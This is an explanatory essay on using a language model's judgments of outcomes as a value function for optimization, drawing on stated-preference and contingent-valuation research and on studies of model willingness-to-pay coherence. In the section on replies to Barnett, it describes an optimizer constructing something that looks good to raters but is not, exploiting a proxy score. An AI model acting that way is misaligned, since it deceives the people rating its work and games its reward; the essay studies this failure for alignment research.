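# Using a model's good-or-bad judgments as a value function: the evidence from stated-preference research

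## The proposal and the survey method that tests it

AI alignment is the field that studies how to get artificial intelligence systems to do what people want. One old way to picture the task starts with a function that takes an outcome and returns how good it is. A machine that reliably worked to raise the function's output would improve the world by that measure. For years, many researchers doubted that anyone could write such a function down. People care about many things and mention few of them, and if a programmer lists only some, the machine will sacrifice the rest to get more of what is on the list.

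Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, suggested a shortcut: describe the outcome in words, ask the model whether it is good or bad, and use the answer as the score. A model in that role is a judge model. Whatever hunts for high scores is the optimizer, which might be a planning program, a step that keeps the best of many candidates, or another model in training. The scoring rule is a value function, in the plain sense of a function from described outcomes to goodness. (Reinforcement learning researchers use the same phrase for expected future reward, which is a different thing.)

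Economists have long used a similar shortcut. Governments need to know what a clean river or a surviving species is worth, but no market sells either, so economists ask people. The answers are called stated preferences, as opposed to revealed preferences, which economists infer from choices whose consequences the chooser bears. The best-known survey method for this is contingent valuation, and its practitioners and critics have gathered a lot of evidence on how such answers go wrong.

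### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) states the shortcut clearly. It was posted on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early debate about AI risk. Barnett had posted a shorter version earlier that year. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and people were arguing over whether its fairly sensible moral answers should make pessimists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had long held alignment to be very hard, more optimistic. Barnett thought the answers should make them more optimistic on one point.

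That point goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, imagined someone who wishes for their mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building. The wish comes true when she is flung out of it. The wisher also wanted her alive and unburned, and wanted many other things that nobody thinks to say. Barnett read the story, and similar MIRI talks that came later, as a claim that it would be hard to write down a function whose judgments match those of ordinary people.

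Barnett thought GPT-4 provided most of such a function. It generally answers ethical questions reasonably and does what the user meant by an instruction. It also gives its judgments when asked, whereas nobody could use a machine to score outcomes if it understood human values perfectly but lied about them or stayed silent. So, Barnett wrote, developers would soon be able to "literally just query" a multimodal GPT-N (a later model that takes in images as well as text) on the goodness or badness of any outcome, and the replies would serve as an adequate "human value function". Adequate meant about as good as an ordinary human. Barnett thought a stricter standard would be unreasonable and would go beyond what the burning-building story required.

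Barnett distinguished specifying the value function from getting a machine to care about it, so that it works to raise the score and doesn't pursue something else it picked up in training. Barnett claimed progress only on specification, and said repeatedly that getting a machine to care remained unsolved. Stated-preference research also bears only on specification, because it concerns how good a verdict is as a measurement, regardless of who or what acts on it.

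In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, wrote the proposal out as a recipe: ask GPT-N whether an outcome is good or bad, use the answer as the reward, train an agent on that reward across many kinds of tasks, and assume that someone solves the problem of caring and fixes the remaining bugs. Barnett hedged about engineering details but agreed that this was basically the idea, and gave it a better than even chance of working to Barnett's own satisfaction. Barnett also conceded that developers would still need better ways to supervise systems far beyond human ability, in part because "weird bugs" might appear once a human-level specification of values was pushed to the extreme. The strong form of the claim therefore covers AI of roughly human ability.

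### The replies

Yudkowsky answered that MIRI had never doubted that a very capable machine could predict what people would approve of. He argued that getting a pattern into a machine's preferences is a different problem from getting it into its predictions, and that progress on prediction helps with alignment about as much as smoother ball bearings help with a perpetual motion machine. Barnett replied that the post had expressly disowned the claim Yudkowsky was attacking. Barnett seems right on the narrow question, because Yudkowsky's point is about preferences and can be entirely correct while a usable scoring function exists. In 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* complaining that it had been misread. He wrote that the essay is about how complex human values are, which matters because that complexity has to end up in the machine's preferences.

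Another exchange concerned the length of the new specification. If human values take an enormous amount of information to describe, a machine is unlikely to arrive at them by chance. One participant summed up Barnett's answer as a line of code that calls GPT and asks it what is good, and Barnett accepted the summary. A sceptic replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is just as short, and that nobody thinks doing so solves alignment. Rob Bensinger, then also at MIRI, challenged optimists to name a concrete way in which good language understanding would help people control a superintelligence.

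The phone analogy drew some fair objections. A person on the phone is slower than the machine that is calling and lacks the context of its decision, whereas a language model could in principle be part of the machine's own reasoning. A commenter posting as Writer added that a model standing in for a human could train another system much faster and for much longer. Barnett later emphasized the same feature, describing the advance as an explicit representation of human values that takes little computation and so can give feedback throughout training. That efficiency is useful, but it doesn't improve any single answer. If the person on the phone makes a systematic mistake, a model that has learned to answer as that person would can repeat the mistake far more often.

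The strongest objection to the proposal concerns optimization. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote that the hard part of specifying values was always "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for", rather than knowing to call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. Soares didn't think a collection of human-level answers to ethical dilemmas would single out those concepts. Barnett answered that GPT-4 could nearly match ordinary people at that task as well. Soares responded that ordinary people can't do it either, at least not directly or in a form fit to give to a superintelligent optimizer. Soares thought careful people might manage it indirectly, by pointing the machine at what they would conclude after long reflection, but expected worse results from pointing it at a language model's picture of those people, because subtle flaws in the picture would compound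 into large differences in the outcome.

Soares also recalled an older thought experiment of Yudkowsky's that illustrates this kind of failure. Suppose a machine has to determine whether its goal is what humans value or only what they rate highly. It can test this by constructing something that looks good to people but isn't. People will rate it highly, which settles the question. A score that matches human values in every ordinary case can still differ from them in cases built to separate the two.

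Others in the thread made similar points. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, granted that GPT-4 was decent at predicting what people would consciously say they prefer when they have little time to think. But he argued that the harder a system optimizes, the more exactly someone has to specify its objective, and that quick conscious answers won't be exact enough. The commenter Writer called the judge's verdicts a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what one cares about, and thought a proxy that a system could exploit was not a solution. The machine learning researcher David Krueger observed that a system acting in a rich environment has more opportunities than a chatbot to exploit a gap between its values and ours. Another commenter disputed even the forecast of human-level judgment, comparing it with self-driving cars, where being right most of the time came far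 sooner than reliably avoiding mistakes.

Another participant framed the worry about optimization in terms of what models are for. The model's answers about values come from predicting how humans talk about morality, and on this view no sane plan would put such a prediction in charge of a superintelligence. That is more assertion than argument. A prediction of moral talk could be an excellent or a poor guide to what people value, depending on how closely what they say matches what they value. Economists have long studied that relation.

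A year later, Barnett stood by the post's content but regretted its careless wording. He now emphasized that language models generally carry out instructions as the user meant them, and that the old fear of a machine following a flawed goal to its literal extreme fits current models badly. In the same round of reviews, Seth Herd called the post extremely important but complained that the discussion "essentially failed to make progress". That is a little harsh, since the thread did isolate a question that evidence can help answer, which is whether outcomes remain good when something searches hard for ones that a judge model will call good. Models have improved enormously since GPT-4, which means better judges but also stronger optimizers that can find where the judges are wrong.

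### Model verdicts as rewards

Developers already train models on the judgments of other models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. At first, the scores for open-ended chat came from people, or from a reward model trained to imitate people's choices between pairs of answers. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model a list of written principles, had it pick the less harmful of two responses, and used its choices in place of human labels for harmlessness. Minae Kwon and colleagues went further in *Reward Design with Language Models* (2023). They described the behaviour they wanted in a prompt to GPT-3, asked it whether an agent's actions, for example in a negotiation, fitted the description, and used the answer directly as the agent's reward.

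More recent methods use rubrics, which are written lists of what a good answer should contain or avoid. The 2025 technical report on Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, describes a critic that compares the model's answers against rubrics for qualities such as clarity and objectivity. The resulting rankings supply the reward on tasks where no program can check the answer. These judges mostly score text, often against instructions that a human wrote. Barnett's judge would have the much larger job of scoring the state of the world by its own sense of what is good. But both kinds of judge supply the reward for training, so an error in either one's verdicts enters the trained model in the same way.

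### Contingent valuation

Since the 1960s, economists have used a method close to the one in the phone-a-friend reply, which was meant to sound absurd. They usually give people a longer briefing first.

Many things people care about have no price, which makes them difficult to value. When a tanker spills oil on a remote coast, fishermen can claim the market value of their lost catch. A family two thousand miles away that will never visit may care very much that the sea otters died, but it has no bill to show a court. Economists call what the family has lost existence value, or passive-use value. Because purchases don't reveal this value, a survey is more or less the only way to measure it. Researchers describe a change with no market price and try to estimate each household's willingness to pay, which is the most it would give up to obtain the change.

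The economist S. V. Ciriacy-Wantrup suggested the idea in 1947. Robert K. Davis first put it into practice in his 1963 Harvard dissertation, which used interviews to estimate what a stretch of the Maine woods was worth to the hunters and tourists who visited it. Davis compared the answers with an estimate based on what visitors spent to travel there, and the two agreed well. This was encouraging, but the comparison is only possible for places that people visit.

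The method became important in the United States in the 1980s, when governments gained the power to sue for damage to natural resources they held in trust for the public. *Ohio v. Department of the Interior*, a 1989 court decision, let them also claim for existence value. In March of that year the tanker *Exxon Valdez* had run aground in Alaska's Prince William Sound and spilled about eleven million gallons of crude oil.

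The state of Alaska commissioned a contingent valuation study from a team under the economist Richard Carson. Interviewers visited roughly a thousand homes around the country, explained the spill with maps and photographs, and described a programme of escort ships that would prevent a second spill like it over the next ten years. They then asked whether the household would vote for the programme if it meant a one-time tax of, for example, $60, and varied the amount between households. Economists call this yes-or-no vote on a policy at a stated cost the referendum format. From the answers, the team estimated a median willingness to pay of about $31 per household, or $2.8 billion across all American households. Exxon settled with the federal and state governments for around $1 billion in 1991, so no court ruled on the estimate.

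With sums like these at stake, Exxon paid for research by economists who argued that survey answers of this kind did not measure economic value. Meanwhile, Congress had told the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to write rules for assessing damage from oil spills. To help decide whether those rules should include existence values from surveys, NOAA convened a panel led by two Nobel laureates, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. The panel heard from 22 experts and reported in 1993. It concluded that a survey could give a court a reliable "starting point" for assessing damages, including existence values, if it met a demanding list of design rules. It placed the burden of proof on whoever ran the survey.

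Government agencies have used contingent valuation widely since then, mainly to weigh the costs and benefits of environmental projects. American examples include water quality and recreation below the Glen Canyon dam, the restoration of Mono Lake and the recovery of salmon spawning grounds. Australian economists used it to value part of what is now Kakadu National Park. After the *Deepwater Horizon* spill of 2010, Richard Bishop and colleagues estimated that Americans would pay at least $17.2 billion to prevent similar damage. But some economists doubt the method. Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman concluded in a 1994 article that a number from contingent valuation was no better than having no number. Peter Abelson, a professional appraiser of development projects, found that the surveys needed more preparation than a consulting job allowed and gave little help where people disputed ownership.

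### How far the parallel goes

A judge model and a survey respondent do much the same job. Each receives a verbal description of some state of affairs and returns a verdict, with no known true value to check it against. Someone then treats the verdict as a measurement and uses it to assess damages or update a model. Language models also learn from text that people wrote, and often from human ratings, so habits in how people talk about value could carry over into a model's verdicts. Researchers can test this easily by putting the same question to a model in a thousand different wordings.

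Three faults that economists have found in survey answers matter most for the proposal. Scope neglect means that judged value rises little or not at all with the quantity of the good. A framing effect is a change in the answer caused by describing the same outcome differently. Hypothetical bias is the difference between how people answer when nothing depends on their answers and how they choose when the consequences are real.

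A model's judgments differ from survey answers in several ways. Willingness to pay is meaningful because money has other uses. A household that votes for the escort ships has $60 less for everything else, and an interviewer can remind it of that. A language model has no budget and pays nothing, so any dollar figure it gives can only be a guess about what people would pay or a way of expressing approval in dollars. It is also unclear whose preference the answer represents. A survey respondent speaks for one household, and the economist decides openly how to add the households together, whereas a model gives a single judgment after its training has already combined many people's preferences in proportions that nobody chose.

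The last difference works against the proposal. Survey designers try out a scenario on small groups and aim to describe the good fairly, whereas an optimizer will favour whichever outcome, or description of an outcome, gets the highest score. The respondents in the *Exxon Valdez* sample did not have to judge a scenario that a machine had picked out of millions because it was the most likely to get a yes.

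## Turning verdicts into a scale that can be maximised

Barnett's judge model outputs "good" or "bad", but an optimizer works with numbers. How much information those numbers must contain depends on the options the optimizer compares.

### Order, scale and sums

When the outcome of each option is certain, a planner only needs to rank the outcomes and choose the best one. Any scores that preserve this ranking lead to the same choice, so scoring three outcomes 0, 6 and 10 works as well as scoring them 0, 36 and 100.

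But plans usually have uncertain results, and then the spacing between scores matters. A planner might have to choose between the middle outcome for certain and a coin toss between the worst and the best. With the first set of scores, the coin toss averages 5, so the planner takes the certain 6. The second set squares those scores, so the coin toss averages 50 and the planner prefers it to the certain 36. For choices among gambles, only the unit and the zero point are arbitrary, as with temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Doubling every score or adding 100 to each therefore changes no decision.

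In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out the conditions under which such a scale exists. The chooser must be able to compare any two gambles, and the comparisons must not run in circles. If one gamble ranks between two others, some mixture of those two must be exactly as good as it. And mixing the same third possibility into two gambles must not change which is better. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests language models against these conditions. The theory also suggests a way to measure how far apart outcomes are on the scale. A researcher can offer a choice between a middle outcome and a gamble that yields either the best outcome or the worst, then raise the chance of the best until the chooser is indifferent. If that happens at 60%, the middle outcome is 60% of the way up the scale from worst to best.

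Training a model raises the same need even when no chance is involved, because a change that improves some answers often makes others worse. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, imagine one model that corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt and a rival that writes slightly better on two others. Counting wins favours the rival, two to one. They prove that no training method that uses only which answer won can always find the model its developer would prefer. They also found such trade-offs in an actual training run, where the error rose on 27% of the test prompts even though the average error fell.

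Adding up scores for separate parts of an outcome requires still more. If one score covers a new bridge and another covers the road to it, their sum is misleading, since the bridge is worth little without the road. The zero point also starts to matter, because adding 1 to every part's score favours whichever outcome has more parts.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that any source of data leaves some set of scoring functions indistinguishable, however much data one collects. This is harmless if they all lead to the same decision. So for each way of getting numbers out of a judge model, one can ask which scores would have produced the same answers, and whether maximising any of them would lead to the same decision.

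### Verdicts and ratings

The crudest score is 1 for "good" and 0 for "bad", which sorts outcomes into two groups. A finer score is the probability, *p*, that the judge model gives to the word "good". Language models already compute a probability for every word they might produce next, so obtaining *p* takes almost no extra computation.

However, *p* tracks how clear the verdict is, so it saturates among the very good outcomes that a maximiser is meant to find. Curing one rare disease and curing every disease are both plainly good, and both might score above 0.999, which leaves almost no basis for ranking one above the other.

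Using the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), stretches the top of the scale because they have no upper limit. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect on two answers that beat an acceptable reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. If the reference is already good, a person would barely notice the difference between them, and a reward model probably can't detect it reliably. But their log-odds differ by 2.3, which under a common training objective multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by ten. Using ln *p* as the reward instead cuts that factor to 1.01.

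Wang and colleagues chose ln *p* because they wanted training to fix poor answers and stop refining excellent ones. Saturation is useful for getting an answer that is good enough, but it is a serious defect if the aim is to find the best outcome available. The verdicts alone don't determine which curve to use, because *p*, ln *p* and the log-odds all put outcomes in the same order.

The curve also determines how scores combine. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of counting as helpful and a 90% chance of counting as harmless, while another has 45% and 99%. Their summed log-odds are equal, because an outstanding score on one property makes up for a poor score on the other. Summing ln *p* instead favours the balanced answer. That sum is the log of the probability that an answer is good in both respects, provided the two judgments are independent once the answer is known. Independence seems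 doubtful for outcomes in the world, since whether a policy counts as fair often depends on whether it counts as effective.

Another approach is to ask for the number directly, as a mark out of ten or a sum of money. A mark out of ten also runs out of room at the top, and nothing makes its steps equal. As Whitfill and Slocum point out, 5 out of 5 is not five times as good as 1 out of 5. Money has no such ceiling, and its units mean the same thing throughout. But a dollar rating is useful only if the ratings fit together:

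rating = *U*(*x*) + *d* + noise

Here *U*(*x*) is the value of the outcome and *d* is whatever the form of the question adds. Averaging repeated answers removes the noise but not *d*.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, measured how large *d* can be. They gave six models a description of what a person wanted in a flight, an apartment or a hotel room, then asked for the most the person would pay for an item. They also offered two items at listed prices and asked how far one price would have to move before the person was indifferent between them. If the person would pay at most $500 for one flight and $400 for another, and both are listed at the same price, the answer to the second question should be $100.

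The two often disagreed, by more than chance could explain in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model. In 2% to 12.5% of comparisons, the two questions clearly favoured different items. Ford and colleagues also looked for the single set of values that best fitted all the answers. Its error was still 2% to 6% of the typical price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. Even for newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the error on hotels was about a fifth. An error of a few percent hardly matters when choosing a flight. But these are ordinary goods, and models are trained on a great deal of text about their market prices, while judgments about the state of the world have no comparable reference.

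### Choices between pairs

Comparisons are easier for the judge, which only has to pick the better of two outcomes. Researchers turn its picks into numbers using a random utility model. They assume that each outcome has an underlying value plus some random noise, which varies between comparisons, and that the judge picks the outcome with the higher total. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed an early version in 1927 and used it to measure, for example, how serious people thought different crimes were. Noise reverses the choice more often when two values are close, so researchers can estimate the gap between them from how often the judge picks each outcome.

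If the noise follows a bell curve, the Thurstone model gives

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

where μ is an outcome's average value, σ is the size of its noise and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, assumes noise of a slightly different shape and has a simpler formula:

P(*x* over *y*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*U*(*x*) − *U*(*y*))))

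Inverting the formula gives a gap in value of ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability that the judge picks *x*. If the judge picks *x* 73% of the time, the implied gap is about 1, and at 95% it is about 2.9.

The scale is measured in units of noise. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits a Thurstone model to a language model's choices and sets the noise, σ, to 1 for every outcome. A gap of 2 then means that two outcomes differ by twice the noise in either one, so the gap measures how reliably the judge tells them apart.

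Suppose a judge model always prefers saving 2,001 birds to saving 2,000. Then P is 1 and the formula gives an infinite gap between them. The gap is also infinite if the judge always prefers saving 200,000 birds to saving 2,000. A fitting program will output some large number for each gap, but that number depends on when the program stops or how heavily it penalises extreme values. So the scale measures how consistently the judge chooses, not how much better one option is than another. A better model with less noisy judgments would make this problem worse, because a perfectly consistent judge's choices give a complete ranking but no information about the distances between options.

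Whitfill and Slocum raise the same problem for ordinary training data. Nearly everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice. Equal choice rates make the two improvements look equally important. Most training sets also hold only one comparison for each pair of answers, so the reward model has to infer the choice rate from similar cases.

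To fix this, they asked people how much they would pay for the better answer. They collected dollar figures for more than 25,000 pairs of chatbot answers, which added 6% to 10% to the time spent on each pair. A model trained on these figures predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on the choices alone. This shows that the choices did not already contain the same information, although training on dollar figures should be expected to help predict dollar figures. The payments were hypothetical, so the figures carry the usual risks of stated preferences.

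### Votes at a price

Economists have long combined choices with money. In the 1970s Daniel McFadden turned random utility into a standard tool for studying choices such as how commuters travel. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), which applies the same framework to language models, splits an option's utility into a systematic part and an unobserved part, much as Thurstone did. Referendum votes like those in the *Exxon Valdez* survey fit the same framework. If *t* is the cost of the policy, *a* its value before anyone pays for it and *b* the value of a dollar, the gap between having the policy and not having it is *a* − *bt*, and

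P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *bt*)))

Half the votes are yes when *bt* equals *a*, so median willingness to pay is *a*/*b*, a result Michael Hanemann published in 1984. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 0.002 per dollar, about 88% vote yes when the policy is free, 73% at $500, half at $1,000 and 12% at $2,000, so the median is $1,000. The mean is also $1,000 if one accepts the formula's implication that the 12% who vote no even when the policy is free would pay to avoid it.

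Dividing *a* by *b* gives a dollar value that doesn't depend on the amount of noise, which plain choices can't give, because both numbers are in units of noise and the units cancel. If the same voters became twice as consistent, *a* would rise to 4 and *b* to 0.004, and the median would still be $1,000. Even for a judge with no noise, the price at which its vote switched would show its value. A researcher could price the rescue of 2,001 birds and of 200,000 separately and compare the two amounts.

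This method depends on votes that respond to the price. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, gave six models a published referendum survey about water quality and asked them to advise a household on how to vote. For a household earning $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 trials of the first round, including those with a tax of $3,000 a year for five years. Because its votes never changed with the price, *b* is zero and *a*/*b* is undefined. GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87% of the time at $3,000. Newer models did much better. At the same price, Claude Sonnet 5 never voted yes and GPT-5.6 Terra did so 8% of the time.

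A model with a flat curve can still state a maximum price. When Alexander and Kling asked Haiku for the most a household should pay, its median answers ran from $575 to $1,650 a year, although the household in that question was richer. An optimizer that used the votes would accept the policy at any price on the survey, while one that used the stated maximum would reject it at $3,000. Alexander and Kling did not swap the order of the yes and no options, so a habit of saying yes could explain part of the flatness.

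### Utility Engineering

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to fit a scale to language models' choices. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, including "You receive a kayak", a 10% fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact. They showed 23 models two events at a time, in a prompt that called them observations about the state of the world. The prompt asked which implied state the model would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer.

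Each pair got 20 answers, ten for each order of the events. The 500 events make 124,750 pairs, so the researchers chose about 9,000 to limit the number of questions. They began with random pairs and fitted a Thurstone model. They then added pairs in batches, favouring those whose events had close fitted values or had appeared in few comparisons, and refitted the model after each batch. The fitted model gave every event an average value and a noise level. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) later used the same kind of model but asked about all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios, ten times each.

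Mazeika and colleagues tested the fit by using it to predict choices between pairs they had held back. It correctly predicted 92% of GPT-4o's choices, compared with 50.3% for a simulated respondent that answered at random. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples showed circular preferences, in which a model picks *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*. More capable models generally gave more coherent answers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the fit on seven newer models, with outcomes such as lives saved in different countries, and correctly predicted 94% of held-back choices on average.

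These results are strong enough to rule out that the answers are noise, but they are mostly about order. The accuracy test depends only on which event the model picks more often, so a 51% preference counts the same as a 99% one. The test pairs were also random, and a random pair from such a varied list often contains one event that is obviously better. An optimizer near the end of its search will compare candidates that all look excellent, and a 92% success rate on random pairs is little evidence of accuracy on those comparisons.

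Their evidence on spacing comes from gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. The researchers fitted values to these in the same way and compared each gamble's value with the average value of its possible results. The two were closer in more capable models. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory requires them to match, so this is the best sign in the paper that the fitted numbers are more than a ranking. Still, a shrinking error on simple gambles falls well short of showing that the spacing is right for outcomes as different as kayaks and asteroids.

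Averaging over the order of the options hides a habit that would matter in use. When GPT-4o had no firm preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever event came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o always answered "A", but when the sum was $10,000 or $1,000, it chose consistently between the money and the car. Mazeika and colleagues read the habit as a way of expressing indifference, and point out that averaging over both orders improves the fit's predictions. But averaging would also cancel a meaningless bias towards one letter, so the improvement doesn't show which reading is right. On either reading, the difference in value between the options is small, but a system that asked each question only once would record a clear preference.

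The events also lack a common starting point. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a model that treats cancer as already cured might give a low value to news of a cure. The scores therefore measure changes from the state of the world the model assumes, whereas Barnett's value function would have to score whole outcomes.

The paper's larger claim is that models have value systems of their own. Zhou and Ackerman tested one implication by telling models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, translation or other writing won a competition. Models did not do better work for outcomes they ranked highly. Judges preferred the version written for a high-ranked outcome 51% of the time, which is about chance, while work written under plain instructions to try hard won 77% of the time. This counts against reading the fitted values as motives, at least in these tasks, but it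 barely weakens Barnett's proposal, which requires only scores from the judge.

The more important limit for that proposal is that coherence doesn't show whether the values are good. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small Llama model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73% to 91% on questions not used in training. They also had a larger Llama model answer as various politicians and fitted values to each politician's answers. The values for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13.

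## Checking judgments that have no answer key

A judge model that shared Sanders's values and one that shared Trump's could both be coherent, so a developer can't rely on coherence alone to decide which scores to maximise. There is also no known correct value for the goodness of an outcome to check the scores against. Economists had the same problem with surveys asking what a household would really give up to save a species, so they needed other ways to judge them. In a 1989 book, Robert Mitchell and Richard Carson adapted checks that other social scientists already used on measures such as intelligence tests.

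### Reliability and three kinds of validity

Reliability concerns random scatter in the answers, and validity concerns systematic error. An archer whose arrows all land in the same spot a foot left of the bullseye is reliable but not valid.

Survey researchers test reliability by asking the same people again some weeks later. To test a judge model, they only have to repeat the prompt. In *A Monte-Carlo Sampling Framework For Reliable Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wadi and Fredette (2025) asked 16 models for the most they would pay for six ordinary products, such as coffee pods and a docking station, and usually collected 100 answers for each. The standard deviation ran from zero to 44% of the average answer. Llama 4 Scout gave practically the same price every time for four of the six products, which makes it reliable but doesn't show that its prices were right. Averaging repeated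 answers evens out the scatter within one model, but developers also replace their models. Alexander and Kling could reach the two newest models in their water-quality study only under undated names, so anyone who repeats the study may be testing different models.

Validity comes in three kinds. Content validity means that the question describes the good, the payment and the decision clearly enough to measure what the researcher wants to know. The survey that Alexander and Kling used is a good example. Its designers worked with ecologists and graphic artists, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and showed respondents six cards depicting rivers in better or worse condition, with icons for swimming, wading, fishing and boating. They left out the scale's technical name, "biological condition gradient". For a judge model, content validity depends on whether the prompt states the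 intended question and whether the model answers it rather than recalling a published result. "Is this outcome good?" does poorly on the first count because it doesn't specify good for whom, compared with what or over how long. The model has to fill in those details, and the developer may never learn how it did.

Construct validity concerns patterns in the answers and has two parts. The theoretical part requires answers to change as theory predicts. Support for a policy should fall as its cost rises, and people should value a large good at least as much as a smaller one that it contains. Similarly, a judge's verdict should change in the right direction when something that matters changes, and stay the same when only an irrelevant detail changes. This test carries over to models most easily because it requires only a prediction about direction, not a true value.

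Convergent validity means that different measures of the same value should agree. Carson and colleagues reported in 1996 that survey values averaged 89% of values inferred from behaviour, such as what people spend on travel. A researcher can test a model's judgments by changing the prompt, the answer format or the scoring method, as Ford and colleagues did when they compared stated prices with price comparisons. If two measures disagree, at least one is wrong, but the test doesn't show which, and even measures that agree may share an error.

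Criterion validity means agreement with a measure that there is good reason to trust more, such as payments of real money or votes in a binding referendum. Alexander and Kling suggest that the equivalent for a model is whether its words match its actions. That would be useful to know about an agent, but it fits Barnett's proposal poorly, because a model that always acted on its judgments would be sincere but could still be wrong about what is good. A better criterion would be how people rate an outcome after living with it, but those ratings are available only for outcomes that have already happened.

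Economists also check whether a survey rewards honest answers and whether respondents believe the survey matters, but both checks assume that respondents have something at stake.

### The water-quality referendum

Alexander and Kling ran the tests that carry over. They took their questions from a survey, published by Christian Vossler and colleagues in 2023, that asked households in the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee river basins to vote on policies for cleaner water. The survey graded water on six levels, from natural (Level 1) to extremely degraded (Level 6). Each policy came with a yearly household tax for five years.

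Alexander and Kling tested three possible improvements. One raised every area by a single level, another brought every area up to at least Level 3, and the most ambitious brought every area up to at least Level 2. Each could apply to the household's own watershed, to a watershed of the same size elsewhere, or to the whole study region, which contained the home and was about 25 times larger. They posed each of these nine scenarios at ten tax levels from $20 to $3,000 a year and at household incomes of $35,000, $75,000 and $200,000. Six models voted ten times on every combination, giving 16,200 votes, all but two of them readable. The models acted as advisers to a family of four, so that advice to pay less for strictly more would count as a mistake. Alexander and Kling defined a model's willingness to pay as the lowest tax at which fewer than half of its votes were yes.

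Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini failed the most basic test because their votes hardly changed with the price, so their answers to the other tests mean little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to price when the clean-up was elsewhere, but voted yes at almost any price when it was in the family's own watershed.

The models passed most of the remaining tests. Willingness to pay never fell with income in 69 comparisons, and the distant watershed was worth less than the local one in all 33. The more ambitious Level 2 policy includes the Level 3 policy, so it should be worth at least as much. It was worth less only once, for Haiku at the lowest income, and chance could explain that.

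The test that separated the models was whether they valued the whole region at least as much as the local watershed inside it. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o failed in five of the eight comparisons that could be scored. GPT-4o's errors could be noise, but one of Sonnet 4.5's was too large to be. For a family earning $35,000, it valued the Level 3 policy at about $1,620 a year in the local watershed and $919 across the whole region. At a tax of $1,200, an optimizer using those values would clean up the local watershed but reject a plan to clean up the whole region, including that watershed.

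Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, the two newest models, passed every theoretical test that could be scored. Their values were still far from those of the people who took the original survey. These are the estimates for a household earning $75,000, in dollars a year:

| Policy | Surveyed households | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local watershed, up one level | 316 | 1,155 | 1,623 |
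| Local watershed, at least Level 2 | 492 | 1,808 | 3,156 |
| Local watershed, at least Level 3 | 217 | 1,220 | 1,184 |
| Distant watershed, up one level | 165 | 462 | 925 |
| Distant watershed, at least Level 2 | 225 | 651 | 801 |
| Distant watershed, at least Level 3 | 95 | 485 | 541 |
| Whole region, up one level | 300 | 1,463 | 2,066 |
| Whole region, at least Level 2 | 463 | 1,753 | 3,156 |
| Whole region, at least Level 3 | 207 | 1,058 | 1,747 |

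Sonnet 5's values average about four times the human ones, and Terra's about six times. This doesn't prove that the models are wrong, because the human figures may be wrong. But Terra's values are also about 50% higher than Sonnet 5's on average, which is too large a difference for both models to be right, even if each model's judgments are coherent.

The table also shows how easy the test is to pass. Theory requires only that the value not fall when the region grows to include more than the local watershed. Averaged over the three improvements, Sonnet 5's value rises by about 2% for an area 25 times larger. For two of the three it falls, though by less than the margin of error. That may be reasonable advice for a family that cares mostly about the river it swims in, but a model used to judge how good the world is would need a better reason to give the other rivers so little weight.

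Another mismatch was that the two newest models overstated the effect of income, though they got its direction right. Economists measure this effect by an elasticity, the percentage rise in value for each 1% rise in income. It is usually well below one for people, but it was between 1.0 and 2.2 for these models as income rose from $35,000 to $75,000.

Convergent validity was worse for the older models. In an earlier round, Alexander and Kling had asked four of them for the highest tax a household earning $100,000 should pay. GPT-4o mini's median answers ranged from $400 to $1,200, which contradicted its votes much as Haiku's did. When the models could reason before answering, Haiku's figures were 2.8 times as high and GPT-4o's were 2.3 times as high. The newest models passed the theoretical tests, but they weren't asked this question.

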